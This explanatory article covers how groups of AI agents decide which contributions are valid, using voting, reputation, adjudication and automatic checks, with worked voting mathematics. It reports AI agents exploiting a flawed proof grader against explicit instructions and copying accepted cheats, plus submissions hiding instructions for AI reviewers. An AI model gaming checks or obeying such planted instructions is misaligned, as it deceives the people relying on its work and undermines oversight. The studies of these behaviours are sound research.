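# How communities of AI agents decide which work is valid: voting, reputation and adjudication

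## What does a community of AI agents decide when it accepts work as valid?

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a computer on which to run programs, that works in a loop, so it can carry out tasks with many steps under little supervision. People now run agents in groups. Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for agents, had more than 167,000 of them at the time of the study *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) and later passed 2.8 million, though some of the posts may come from human accounts. Other groups are smaller and are given work to do. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe telling coding agents to make progress in several areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas, and within weeks they had the material for 45 potential papers. A group like this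 needs a way to decide which work its members can build on.

A *contribution* is a piece of work that an agent submits to the community, such as a proof, a patch to a program, a dataset or a paper. It is *valid* if it meets the community's standard for that kind of work, whether or not the community recognises that it does. A *reviewer* is an agent that gives a verdict on another agent's contribution. The community's decision to accept or reject a contribution can be wrong. Accepting invalid work is a *false acceptance*, and rejecting valid work is a *false rejection*.

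A result can be true and still not count as valid. In one of Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, the agents computed lower bounds for a set of 289 benchmark problems and attached to each bound a certificate, a file of evidence that a separate program can check. They reported certified bounds for 269 problems. Later an agent audited the checking program and found that it had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program and rechecked the old records, and 188 bounds passed. A new campaign then raised the number to 203. Nobody showed any of the bounds to be false, but the ones that dropped out still failed as certified bounds, because each bound needed a justification that held up, even if the number was right.

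### Precision and recall

Suppose a community receives 100 contributions, of which 50 are valid. It accepts 60, and 45 of those are valid.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Invalid | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted work that is valid, here 45 out of 60 items, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of valid work that the community accepts, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision matters to anyone who wants to use the accepted work, since one in four accepted items is invalid, while those who submit valid work care about recall.

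It is easy to raise precision or recall if the other doesn't matter. A community that accepts everything has a recall of 100% and, here, a precision of 50%. One that accepts only the ten contributions it is most sure of, all of them valid, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%. A sensible balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A flawed patch in widely used software can do a lot of damage, while an agent can often propose a rejected idea again later.

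Precision also depends on how much of the submitted work is valid. The reviewers in the table accept 90% of valid work and 30% of invalid work. If only 10 of 100 contributions are valid, they will accept 9 valid ones and 27 invalid ones. Precision then falls to 25%, although the reviewers are as good as before. This matters especially for agents, because they can submit a great deal of bad work with little effort.

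In practice, nobody has a full count of the valid and invalid work that a community accepted and rejected. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* on a conference they organized for papers written mainly by AI agents. It received 253 complete submissions, and three language models scored each one from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more went to human experts, and the programme committee accepted 48. No human expert assessed the other 174 at that stage, so the conference's recall, the share of valid papers it accepted, is unknown.

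### Three kinds of validity question

How well a community can do depends heavily on what it is asking.

**A program can settle some questions.** The clearest case is a formal proof written in a language such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. If the proof uses no unproved assumptions, nobody has to read it to know that it holds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight kinds of check by how sound they are and how hard it would be for an agent to pass them without being right, and puts proof checkers at the top. Executable tests come next. Passing them shows that a program behaves as required on the tested inputs, which is less than a proof but still doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

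**Repeating the work can settle others.** If a paper reports that one method beats another by four points on a dataset, a reviewer with the code and data can run the comparison again. Human reviewers seldom do this, because a rerun can take days or weeks. Agents have more time, but they need the materials. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Repeating a physical experiment also requires a laboratory.

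It takes judgement to decide whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether the conclusion is a fair reading of the evidence. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers reviewed papers that agents had produced on research questions the reviewers had themselves published on. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both reviewers found no novel contribution, and one of them, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. Rerunning the code would not have exposed this problem, because the conclusion would not follow even if every number were reproduced.

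People disagree about such questions too. At NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, the organizers sent roughly 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.49 for the agreement between the committees. F1 combines precision and recall (twice their product, divided by their sum) and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. The community in the table above would score 0.82. The comparison is loose because F1 tends to fall when good work is rarer, and because the 0.49 treats one committee's decisions as the correct answers when scoring the other's. Still, 0.49 is too low for expert acceptance to serve as the definition of validity for work of this kind.

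A single contribution usually raises more than one kind of question. If a paper has a machine-checked proof, the checker shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means the same as the English sentence in the abstract or that the theorem is new. (Even a careful search can show only that nobody found the theorem in the literature they could reach.) Ding and colleagues think the common mistake is to trust the rest of a work because its best-checked part is sound. The remedy is to ask what, if anything, has checked each claim. Gusev and Bernal Neira partly did this in their instructions to their agents, which required a formal proof for mathematical claims, a second computation for numerical ones, and a review of every claim by a new agent with no memory of the work.

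### Four ways to reach a decision

*Voting* combines several reviewers' verdicts into one decision by a fixed procedure, the voting rule. The rule usually sets a *threshold*, the share of favourable votes needed for acceptance, and often a *quorum*, the minimum number of reviewers who must vote for the result to count.

*Reputation* is a score that the community computes from an agent's past conduct. The community can use it to give agents with good records more weight in a vote, or to choose who may review. On Moltbook, the score is made up of "karma" points.

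In *adjudication*, one agent, one person or a small appointed panel decides whether work is valid. This is quick and always produces an answer, but the answer depends on who the adjudicator is.

An *automatic check* is a program, such as a proof checker or a test suite, that tests a contribution by a fixed procedure. Its result does not depend on how many agents would prefer a different one, but it tests only what somebody wrote it to test.

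Communities can combine these, and Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes a protocol that does so.

### How agents differ from human reviewers

All four are old mechanisms designed for people, and they implicitly rely on several facts about human reviewers that don't hold for agents.

Copying an agent costs almost nothing, so one operator can outvote ten real reviewers by starting eleven copies and registering each as a separate account (a *Sybil identity*). Getting eleven extra votes on a human committee would require finding eleven people. Bans are also less effective, because an operator whose agent is banned can register it again under another name.

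Many agents run on the same underlying model, so they tend to make mistakes on the same items (*correlated errors*). Asking two of them to review a piece of work is closer to asking one human referee twice than to asking two referees with different reading and experience. A vote among such agents therefore provides less information than the number of voters suggests.

Johnson points out that an agent the community sanctions in one round may not remember it in the next, in which case a penalty meant to teach a lesson does nothing. The community's software then has to enforce the restriction itself, for instance by blocking the account from voting. But many agents on Moltbook and similar sites run on software that gives them persistent memory, and the people who operate an agent can remember the sanction even if the agent doesn't.

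A contribution can also contain instructions to its reviewer, such as a hidden request for a high score. A human referee would merely find this odd, but a language model may obey it. Bianchi and colleagues scanned their submissions for such instructions and found them in two papers.

The most obvious difference between AI and human reviewers is speed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in under a day, for less than a dollar each. Human review at the same conference needed more than 28,000 committee members. The AI reviews carried no scores and replaced no human reviewer, so these figures are evidence of how quickly and cheaply an AI can write reviews, not of how well it would decide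 which papers to accept. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones at identifying technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were somewhat more likely to contain such errors. Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

Communities of AI agents need review that takes little human time, because producing the work now takes little time too. Gusev and Bernal Neira have 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes to check. At three working days each, which they think is probably too few, checking them all would take one person about 160 working days. Their agents produced everything in a few weeks, and spent most of that time waiting for usage limits to reset. A community that works at this pace will leave most of its verdicts to agents, whether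 or not they judge well.

### Agreeing and being right

Computer science has a long-standing theory of how a group of machines can reach a joint decision. A typical example is a bank that keeps copies of its ledger on seven computers. Every copy has to record the same payments in the same order, even if some of the computers break or an attacker takes control of them. A computer has a *Byzantine fault* if it may behave in any way at all, including sending conflicting messages to other computers. A protocol that still works with a limited number of such computers is *Byzantine fault tolerant*.

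*On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a consensus protocol has to achieve. Termination means that every correct computer eventually decides. Agreement means that no two correct computers decide differently. A group could satisfy both by always deciding on the same default value, so the definition adds a third property, confusingly called validity. In this literature, validity ties the decision to what the computers proposed. Under one classic version, Strong Validity, if all the correct computers propose the same value, the group may decide only that value.

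The same rule applies when seven reviewers replace the seven computers and a flawed proof replaces the payment. If all seven follow the protocol, overlook the flaw and propose "accept", Strong Validity *requires* the group to accept. The community has then made a false acceptance even though the protocol worked perfectly. This would not be a defect in the ledger, because it hardly matters which of two payments comes first as long as every copy has them in the same order. But whether a proof is flawed doesn't depend on what the reviewers agree on.

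One version of validity, called External Validity, also requires the decision to pass a fixed test. In a digital currency, the test might be that nobody spends the same coin twice. This works when a program can settle the question, but there is no such test for questions that only judgement can settle.

Language models can struggle even to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random starting number and asked the group to agree on any one of those numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. Of 600 runs with no saboteurs, 41.6% ended in a proper agreement, and groups of sixteen did worse than groups of four. In most of the failed runs, the agents ran out of time. The models were small (8 and 14 billion parameters), and stronger ones may well do better. But a community doesn't have to rely on models to reach agreement,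 because ordinary software can collect and count the votes.

Ordinary software cannot repair the votes themselves. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), a theoretical paper that also positions its authors' own project, OpenKedge, studies reviewers who are "honest" only in the sense that they follow the protocol, and who still approve something invalid. With seven reviewers, of whom at most two are Byzantine, the usual threshold is five votes, because any two groups of five share at least three members. At least one of those three is honest and won't sign two conflicting decisions, so the group can never certify two conflicting results.

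The vote can still certify invalid work. To account for this, He and Yu add *e*, the maximum number of honest reviewers who may endorse the same invalid contribution. With two Byzantine reviewers, that contribution can collect 2 + *e* votes, which reaches the threshold of five if *e* is 3. Raising the threshold to six would let the two Byzantine reviewers block everything by staying silent, because at most the five honest reviewers would then vote for valid work. So with *e* at 3, no threshold both keeps invalid work out and guarantees that valid work gets in. With *e* at 2, a threshold of five does both, but only if every honest reviewer recognises valid work and votes in time. Adding reviewers will help if *e* grows more slowly than the group, but there is little reason to expect that if the new reviewers are copies of the model already on the panel.

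## What happened when AI agents had to judge one another's work?

In a swarm of agents that Google DeepMind ran in 2026, a grading program determined which proofs counted as valid. There was no vote or quorum, and no agent could overrule the program.

### Invalid proofs that no agent could remove

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published the run that September as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures, written in Lean, to prove together. The conjectures ranged from easy exercises to open problems. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had the same core prompt, the technology site tbreak reports. They differed only in their mathematical specialties, which the researchers assigned at random. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that they were peers at a scientific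 conference, that their proofs had to be genuine, and that the system would detect any attempt to get round the check and give no credit for it.

According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents could post on a public bulletin board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. When a proof passed the grader, the software added it to the library and the problem closed permanently, so only the first agent to submit a passing proof could claim the problem. Agents could also send bug reports and complaints to the organizers through a separate channel.

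A flaw in the grader let files pass without proving the required conjecture. In the first 57 minutes, the swarm solved 37 problems with valid proofs. An agent called prover-theta then found the flaw, and over the next 27 minutes the grader accepted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems. The share of accepted proofs that were valid fell from 100% to 52% (37 of 71).

The library sped this up. Agents that searched it for useful techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they passed and copied the method into their own notes. A file's presence in the library showed only that the grader had accepted it, but other agents had good reason to take it as a sign of sound work.

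Fairly few agents cheated. Since there were 100 of them, the percentages that the researchers reported are also head counts.

| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the hole and ignored the rule |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used the hole |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Worked on real proofs until no problems were left |

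*Import AI 472*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes why the converts began to cheat. Some had watched false proofs enter the library without penalty, and one wrote that the warning in the prompt "now appears to be a bluff". Others kept losing problems to cheaters while still working on a genuine proof. Each problem closed after the first accepted submission, so an agent that took an hour to prove something properly could lose to one that faked it in a minute.

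The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14. An agent called prover-beta audited the library and privately told three other agents that the proofs were fake. It asked the organizers to disqualify the cheaters and announced that it would stop proving things until they restored integrity. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in its own test file but didn't submit the result. It posted a public warning, sent a bug report and quit. Prover-phi asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some converts, proposed repairs to the grader.

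None of this removed a proof from the library. Clark reports that the agents had no way to dispute a claim, remove an entry or penalize another agent. Only the organizers could, and nobody read the complaints channel until the run was over. The boycott may have helped the cheaters a little, because each agent that stopped working left them with less competition for the remaining problems.

A vote might have reversed the false acceptances. If all the whistleblowers had voted to remove the false proofs and all the cheaters had voted to keep them, removal would have won with 63% of the 38 votes. But with a quorum of half the swarm, the result would have counted only if at least 12 of the 62 unaware agents had also voted, and somebody would first have had to explain the problem to them. An adjudicator could have acted faster, because prover-rho already had a file that demonstrated the flaw.

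Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", as quoted by tbreak. They draw on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities govern shared resources, and recommend penalties that rise with repeated offences, procedures for resolving disputes and a say for the agents in setting the rules. They also argue against closing off communication between agents. The library and messages that spread the false proofs also let the whistleblowers find them and warn others.

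The researchers are less convincing when they play down repairs to the grader. They expect exploiters to find new flaws faster than anyone can fix the old ones. That may be right in the long run, but a better grader would have rejected all 34 of these proofs. The stronger argument for a dispute procedure is that any grader may have another flaw, and without one, any false proof accepted because of that flaw will stand.

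The counts above describe one run, but the same division into cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in others. The agents divided this way even though they had identical weights. Copies of a model may share blind spots, but they can still behave differently when they have read different messages or lost different problems. One agent, prover-phi, guessed that the organizers had planted the open problems to test the agents' conduct. If other agents suspected the same, there may have been more whistleblowers than there would be in ordinary work.

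### How AI reviewers' scores compared with human scores

The human organizers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, could overrule the AI reviewers. They made the final decisions after reading both the AI and human reviews.

The three AI reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Bianchi and colleagues gave them the same instructions, based on NeurIPS's reviewing guidelines. The researchers had first tried the instructions on past papers from ICLR, another machine learning conference, and revised them to bring the AI scores closer to human reviewers' scores. Even so, the three models used the six-point scale very differently.

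| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

A paper needed an average score of 4.0 from its three reviewers to reach a human expert. A 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others was enough, so a paper could get through even if two reviewers scored it below the middle of the scale.

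Gemini was much too generous to some papers and roughly right about others, which is harder to correct than a uniform bias. If it had added two points to every paper, the ranking would have stayed the same and the organizers could have raised the threshold. In one example from Bianchi and colleagues, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either left some experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results.

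The average correlation between two AI reviewers' scores was 0.48, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. So the reviewers agreed moderately about which papers were better, but the correlation doesn't show how often they were right.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers, so a second AI reviewer adds less that is new than a second human does. AI reviewers can still usefully add to a human panel, since about a quarter of their points had no similar counterpart in the human reviews.

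The human experts scored only papers that had already done well with the AI reviewers. This selection favours papers that an AI reviewer had overrated, so it probably makes Gemini's distance from the human scores in the table larger than it would be across all submissions. A small distance also does not prove good judgement. If most human scores were 3 or 4, a program that gave every paper 3.5 would come very close to them without distinguishing good papers from bad ones. Each human score came from a single expert, so the comparison does not show whether GPT-5 was further from that expert than a second expert would have been.

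The AI reviewers caught real mistakes. One noticed that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. All three reviewers noticed that another paper's abstract didn't match its contents. The organizers also ran a program that searched the web for every reference in every submission. It found nothing suspicious in 111 papers, or 44%, and flagged at least one possibly invented reference in each of the others.

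Checks like these cannot show whether a paper is worth reading. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* quotes a scientist who found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". If the community requires papers to be important, those papers were not valid contributions, even if they contained few mistakes.

### Running the code as well as reading the paper

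The mistakes in those examples were visible on the page, but many mistakes in computational research are in the code, where a reviewer who reads only the manuscript won't see them. A later experiment let agents inspect the code.

From 19 August to 12 November 2026, alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, hosted a community of 936 agents from 35 laboratories. Its report, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared a week later and had not been peer reviewed. Each agent typically led one study, from the reading to the final paper, while exchanging criticism and programs with others. The agents produced 936 studies and about 9,500 messages.

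In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), people chose the broad topics and set the budgets, but they were not supposed to write code, debug it or edit the papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined fairly small language models with public weights, so other agents could check the results by running programs. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from, so a reviewer who doubted a number could go straight to its file.

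Agents often corrected themselves in public. In the first laboratory to join, 20 of 62 agents withdrew or amended their own claims before publication, 32 times in total and often within hours. Times Higher Education quotes one that posted an "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE" and explained that it did not want to wait until the end of the study to share it. These corrections are encouraging, but they include only mistakes that agents acknowledged, so we don't know how many went unnoticed or what happened when an author and a critic disagreed. Admitting a mistake was probably also easier here than in DeepMind's swarm, where an agent that gave up a proof would have lost the problem to somebody else, because an agent here could correct a claim and still publish its study.

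In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as its authors, editors and reviewers. Reviewers read the code that came with a paper and reran experiments on the original data, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The editor kept a public log of its mistakes. One week is too short to learn whether authors would have accepted the journal's rejections, or whether other agents would have stopped building on work it found flawed.

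Times Higher Education reports that running the code exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the manuscripts. In those text-only reviews, agents often overlooked errors in experimental code. They also overstated null findings, where an experiment detects no effect.

Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a set of important review comments that the project checked by rerunning code and comparing data. After these checks, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases (49%), but it is unclear from the report whether this was the paper's conclusion or the reviewer's. If it was the paper's, about half of the papers in question had a main result that did not hold up. If it was the reviewer's, about half of the reviews had reached the wrong conclusion, and a community that relied on them would have made many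 false acceptances or rejections.

On either reading, the answer changed about half the time, which is a strong argument for rerunning the code when a reviewer raises something important. But 49% probably overstates the error rate of the whole community, because the 156 cases came from important review comments, and papers that attract such comments are probably more likely than others to contain errors.

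The project also compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human ones. Two AI judges scored both sets without knowing who had written them. iXBT reports average scores out of ten:

| Quality | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The first two rows may make the agents' work look better than it is. According to Times Higher Education, the ratings of novelty and significance were based on text. If the judges also scored rigour from the text, they could not have seen the coding errors that the project often found by running the programs, because a paper can describe a careful experiment that its code doesn't carry out. Another comparison showed a much larger difference in novelty. In that comparison, 89% of the human papers introduced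 a new method, concept or way of setting up a problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

The laboratories in the project themselves reported how much their staff had intervened, so some of the good conduct may owe more to people than the figures show. All the research was computational, so the results may not carry over to fields that need physical experiments.

### Does it help to reverse a bad decision?

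The alphaXiv community may have done better than DeepMind's swarm for reasons other than its ability to rerun code and the swarm's lack of a way to settle disputes. The two communities also differed in their models, their tasks and what an agent gained by cheating. Agents in the swarm were racing for a limited number of problems, which alone might explain much of the cheating. To isolate the effect of a dispute procedure, researchers would have to run the same swarm many times and let the agents suspend an accepted proof in only half of the runs.

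Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did something close to this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' earlier work and whether that work was labelled as accepted by the system.

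Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. So a false acceptance left a bad program in the record and also changed what the next agents submitted, as seems to have happened in DeepMind's library.

Reversing the acceptance of a cheat made agents less likely to copy it, but most still did. In one experiment, some agents saw a line under the accepted cheat saying that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater. The share who copied it fell from 96% to 68%.

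Accurate review did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the submissions before other agents saw them, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, 59 went on to cheat, although nearly all of them had seen it marked as rejected. One likely reason is that the rejected program stayed in the record, where they could see a method that worked on the faulty test. Vaid did not test whether deleting it would have helped. If it does, a community also has to decide what to do with rejected work, and deleting it would prevent other agents from checking whether the rejection was fair.

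Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent warned the team about a cheat that carried no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In DeepMind's swarm, prover-rho said in its public warning that all the problems had already been solved. The false proofs were in the library by then, so the warning came too late to protect anything.

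A second warning can reduce cheating further. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings.

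Vaid recommends that a system run hidden tests and let warnings reach the team before it labels anything as accepted. A community could do this by giving new work provisional status for a fixed time, during which any agent may object. The delay would slow down honest agents too, and someone would still have to rule on the objections.

These results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual because an honest agent could never pass every test. The agents in DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, had solved 37 problems honestly before any of them cheated. Vaid wrote the audit notice, and no agent in that experiment had to investigate a disputed submission or decide whether to reverse its acceptance, so it remains unknown how often agents with that power would use it correctly.

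## When does a majority vote give the right answer?

The simplest way for agents to rule on disputed work is by majority vote. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be right much more often than any of its members. His theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but language models usually don't.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number *n* of reviewers vote on whether a contribution is valid. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent: if one reviewer misjudges a contribution, the others are no more likely than usual to misjudge it too. The majority is right when more than half of the reviewers are, and the probability of that is

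$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly *k* reviewers are right. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, four 36.0% and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

If *p* is above one half, every extra pair of reviewers makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Adding two reviewers to the five can change the result only if the five split three to two. In that case, two right newcomers correct a wrong majority, and two wrong ones overturn a right majority. When *p* is 70%, a three-to-two majority is 7/3 times as likely to be right as wrong, but the newcomers are (7/3)² times as likely to be both right as both wrong. They therefore correct a wrong majority more often than they overturn a right one, and accuracy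 rises to 87.4%.

If *p* is below one half, a majority is less likely to be right than a single reviewer, and adding more reviewers makes it even less likely. For example, if five reviewers are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right 31.7% of the time.

How many reviewers a community needs depends heavily on how good they are. At 70% each, 31 are enough to bring the chance of a wrong majority below 1%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, uses a standard bound on this chance:

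$$\Pr(\text{wrong majority})\le e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$$

The bound overestimates how many reviewers are needed, giving 59 where 31 are enough, but it shows how that number grows as reviewers become less accurate. An accuracy of 55% is a quarter as far above 50% as an accuracy of 70%, so a community needs sixteen times as many reviewers at 55% for the same guarantee.

A majority vote can still have low precision when valid work is rare. If only 10 of 100 contributions are valid, and the five reviewers each judge both valid and invalid work correctly 70% of the time, their majority accepts on average 8.4 valid contributions and 14.7 invalid ones, so only 36% of the accepted contributions are valid. To raise precision, the community has to change the voting rule or the reviewers.

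### Why simple majority is the default

Condorcet's theorem says how accurate a majority is. It doesn't say why a community should use simple majority in the first place. Kenneth May, an American mathematician, supplied a reason in 1952. He considered rules for choosing between two options and asked for the following:

- The rule always gives a result, which may be a tie.
- It treats all voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters.
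- It treats both options alike, so if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- One more vote for an option breaks a tie in its favour, and never hurts it otherwise.

Simple majority is the only rule that does all of this. Suppose two reviewers vote to accept a contribution, two vote to reject it and a fifth abstains. The result can't depend on who voted which way, and the rule can't favour acceptance or rejection, so the vote is a tie. If the fifth reviewer now votes to accept, the tie breaks and acceptance wins three to two. The same reasoning applies to any numbers, so the option with more votes always wins.

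This makes simple majority a sensible default when a community has no reason to treat the reviewers or the verdicts differently. In reviewing, it often has reason to do both, because some reviewers are better than others and accepting a flawed proof may do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

### Reviewers of unequal skill

The best way to weight votes depends on how much each vote changes the odds that a contribution is valid. Suppose a contribution is equally likely to be valid or invalid before anyone votes, and a reviewer who is right with probability *p* votes to accept it. The reviewer would accept a valid contribution with probability *p* and an invalid one with probability 1 − *p*. The vote therefore multiplies the odds that the contribution is valid by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote to reject would divide them by the same number.

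If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the community can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote should count with a weight of

$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The community accepts the contribution if the reviewers in favour have more total weight than those against. Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman also prove in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) that no other rule is right more often when voters are independent and both options start out equally likely.

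For example, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and a reviewer who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. Five 60% reviewers who agree change the odds by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. This is less than 9, so the community should side with the 90% reviewer over the five. Six who agree change the odds by a factor of about 11.4, so the community should side with the six.

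Giving every reviewer an equal vote can make a panel less accurate than its best reviewer. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 78.6% of the time, so the community would do better to follow the best reviewer alone. Weighted voting does this, because the other four have less combined weight than the best reviewer. With six weaker reviewers instead of four, the weighted vote is right 90.1% of the time. That is only a tenth of a percentage point better than the best reviewer alone, because the six overrule it only when they all disagree with it.

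A reviewer that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is right less often gets a negative weight, so the community should count its vote for the other side. Weights grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. A reviewer at 99% has about twice the weight of one at 90%, and one that is never wrong would outvote all the others combined. Estimating skill from a track record is a separate problem, because an agent with twenty correct verdicts out of twenty may have had easy cases.

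Many reviewers are also better at recognizing valid work than invalid work, or the reverse. The reviewers in the precision and recall example accepted 90% of valid work and 30% of invalid work. A vote to accept from one of them triples the odds that a contribution is valid (0.9/0.3), while a vote to reject divides those odds by seven (0.7/0.1). A community that knows these rates should give more weight to their rejections than to their approvals.

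### How many votes to require

By the same calculation, accepting a contribution is worthwhile when the odds that it is valid are greater than the harm from a false acceptance divided by the harm from a false rejection. If a false acceptance does nine times as much harm as a false rejection, the odds must be better than 9 to 1.

If five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time and a contribution starts with even odds of being valid, each vote in favour multiplies those odds by 7/3 and each vote against divides them by 7/3. A three-to-two vote in favour brings the odds to only 7/3, or about 2.3 to 1. A four-to-one vote brings them to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is enough, so the community should require four votes out of five.

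The table shows the penalty each threshold would incur on 50 valid and 50 invalid contributions, with one point for each false rejection and nine for each false acceptance.

| Votes required | Valid work accepted | Invalid work accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 81.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 52.8% | 3.1% | 37.4 |
| 5 of 5 | 16.8% | 0.2% | 42.7 |

Rejecting everything without a vote would give a loss of 50. A simple majority vote is therefore worse than having no reviewers, even though each reviewer is right 70% of the time and the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

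In general, let κ (kappa) be the cost of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection, multiplied by the odds that a contribution is invalid before the vote. With *n* equally good independent reviewers, the community should accept a contribution if the number of votes in favour, *k*, satisfies

$$k>\frac{n}{2}+\frac{\log\kappa}{2\log\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

When valid work is rare, a community should require more votes to accept a contribution, just as it should when false acceptances are worse than false rejections. If the two mistakes are equally bad but only one contribution in ten is valid, κ is again 9 and the community again needs four votes. Requiring four votes instead of a simple majority raises precision from 36% to 66%. If false acceptances are also nine times as bad as false rejections, κ is 81 and even a unanimous vote of five isn't enough, because it changes the odds by a factor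 of only 69. The community would need more or better reviewers before it could accept anything.

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, derived the best majority from the size of the group, the members' ability and any initial bias towards the status quo. In their formula, the number of votes required beyond half doesn't depend on the size of the group. With κ at 9 and reviewers who are right 70% of the time, it is always about 1.3 votes. Five reviewers therefore need four votes, or 80%, but 101 need only 52, or about 51%. This makes a fixed rule of two-thirds or three-quarters hard to justify for a large group of independent reviewers. Such a rule may still make sense if the reviewers' errors are correlated, because the hundredth vote then adds much less evidence than it would if the errors were independent.

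### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A common way to express the effect of correlation is the *effective number* of voters:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

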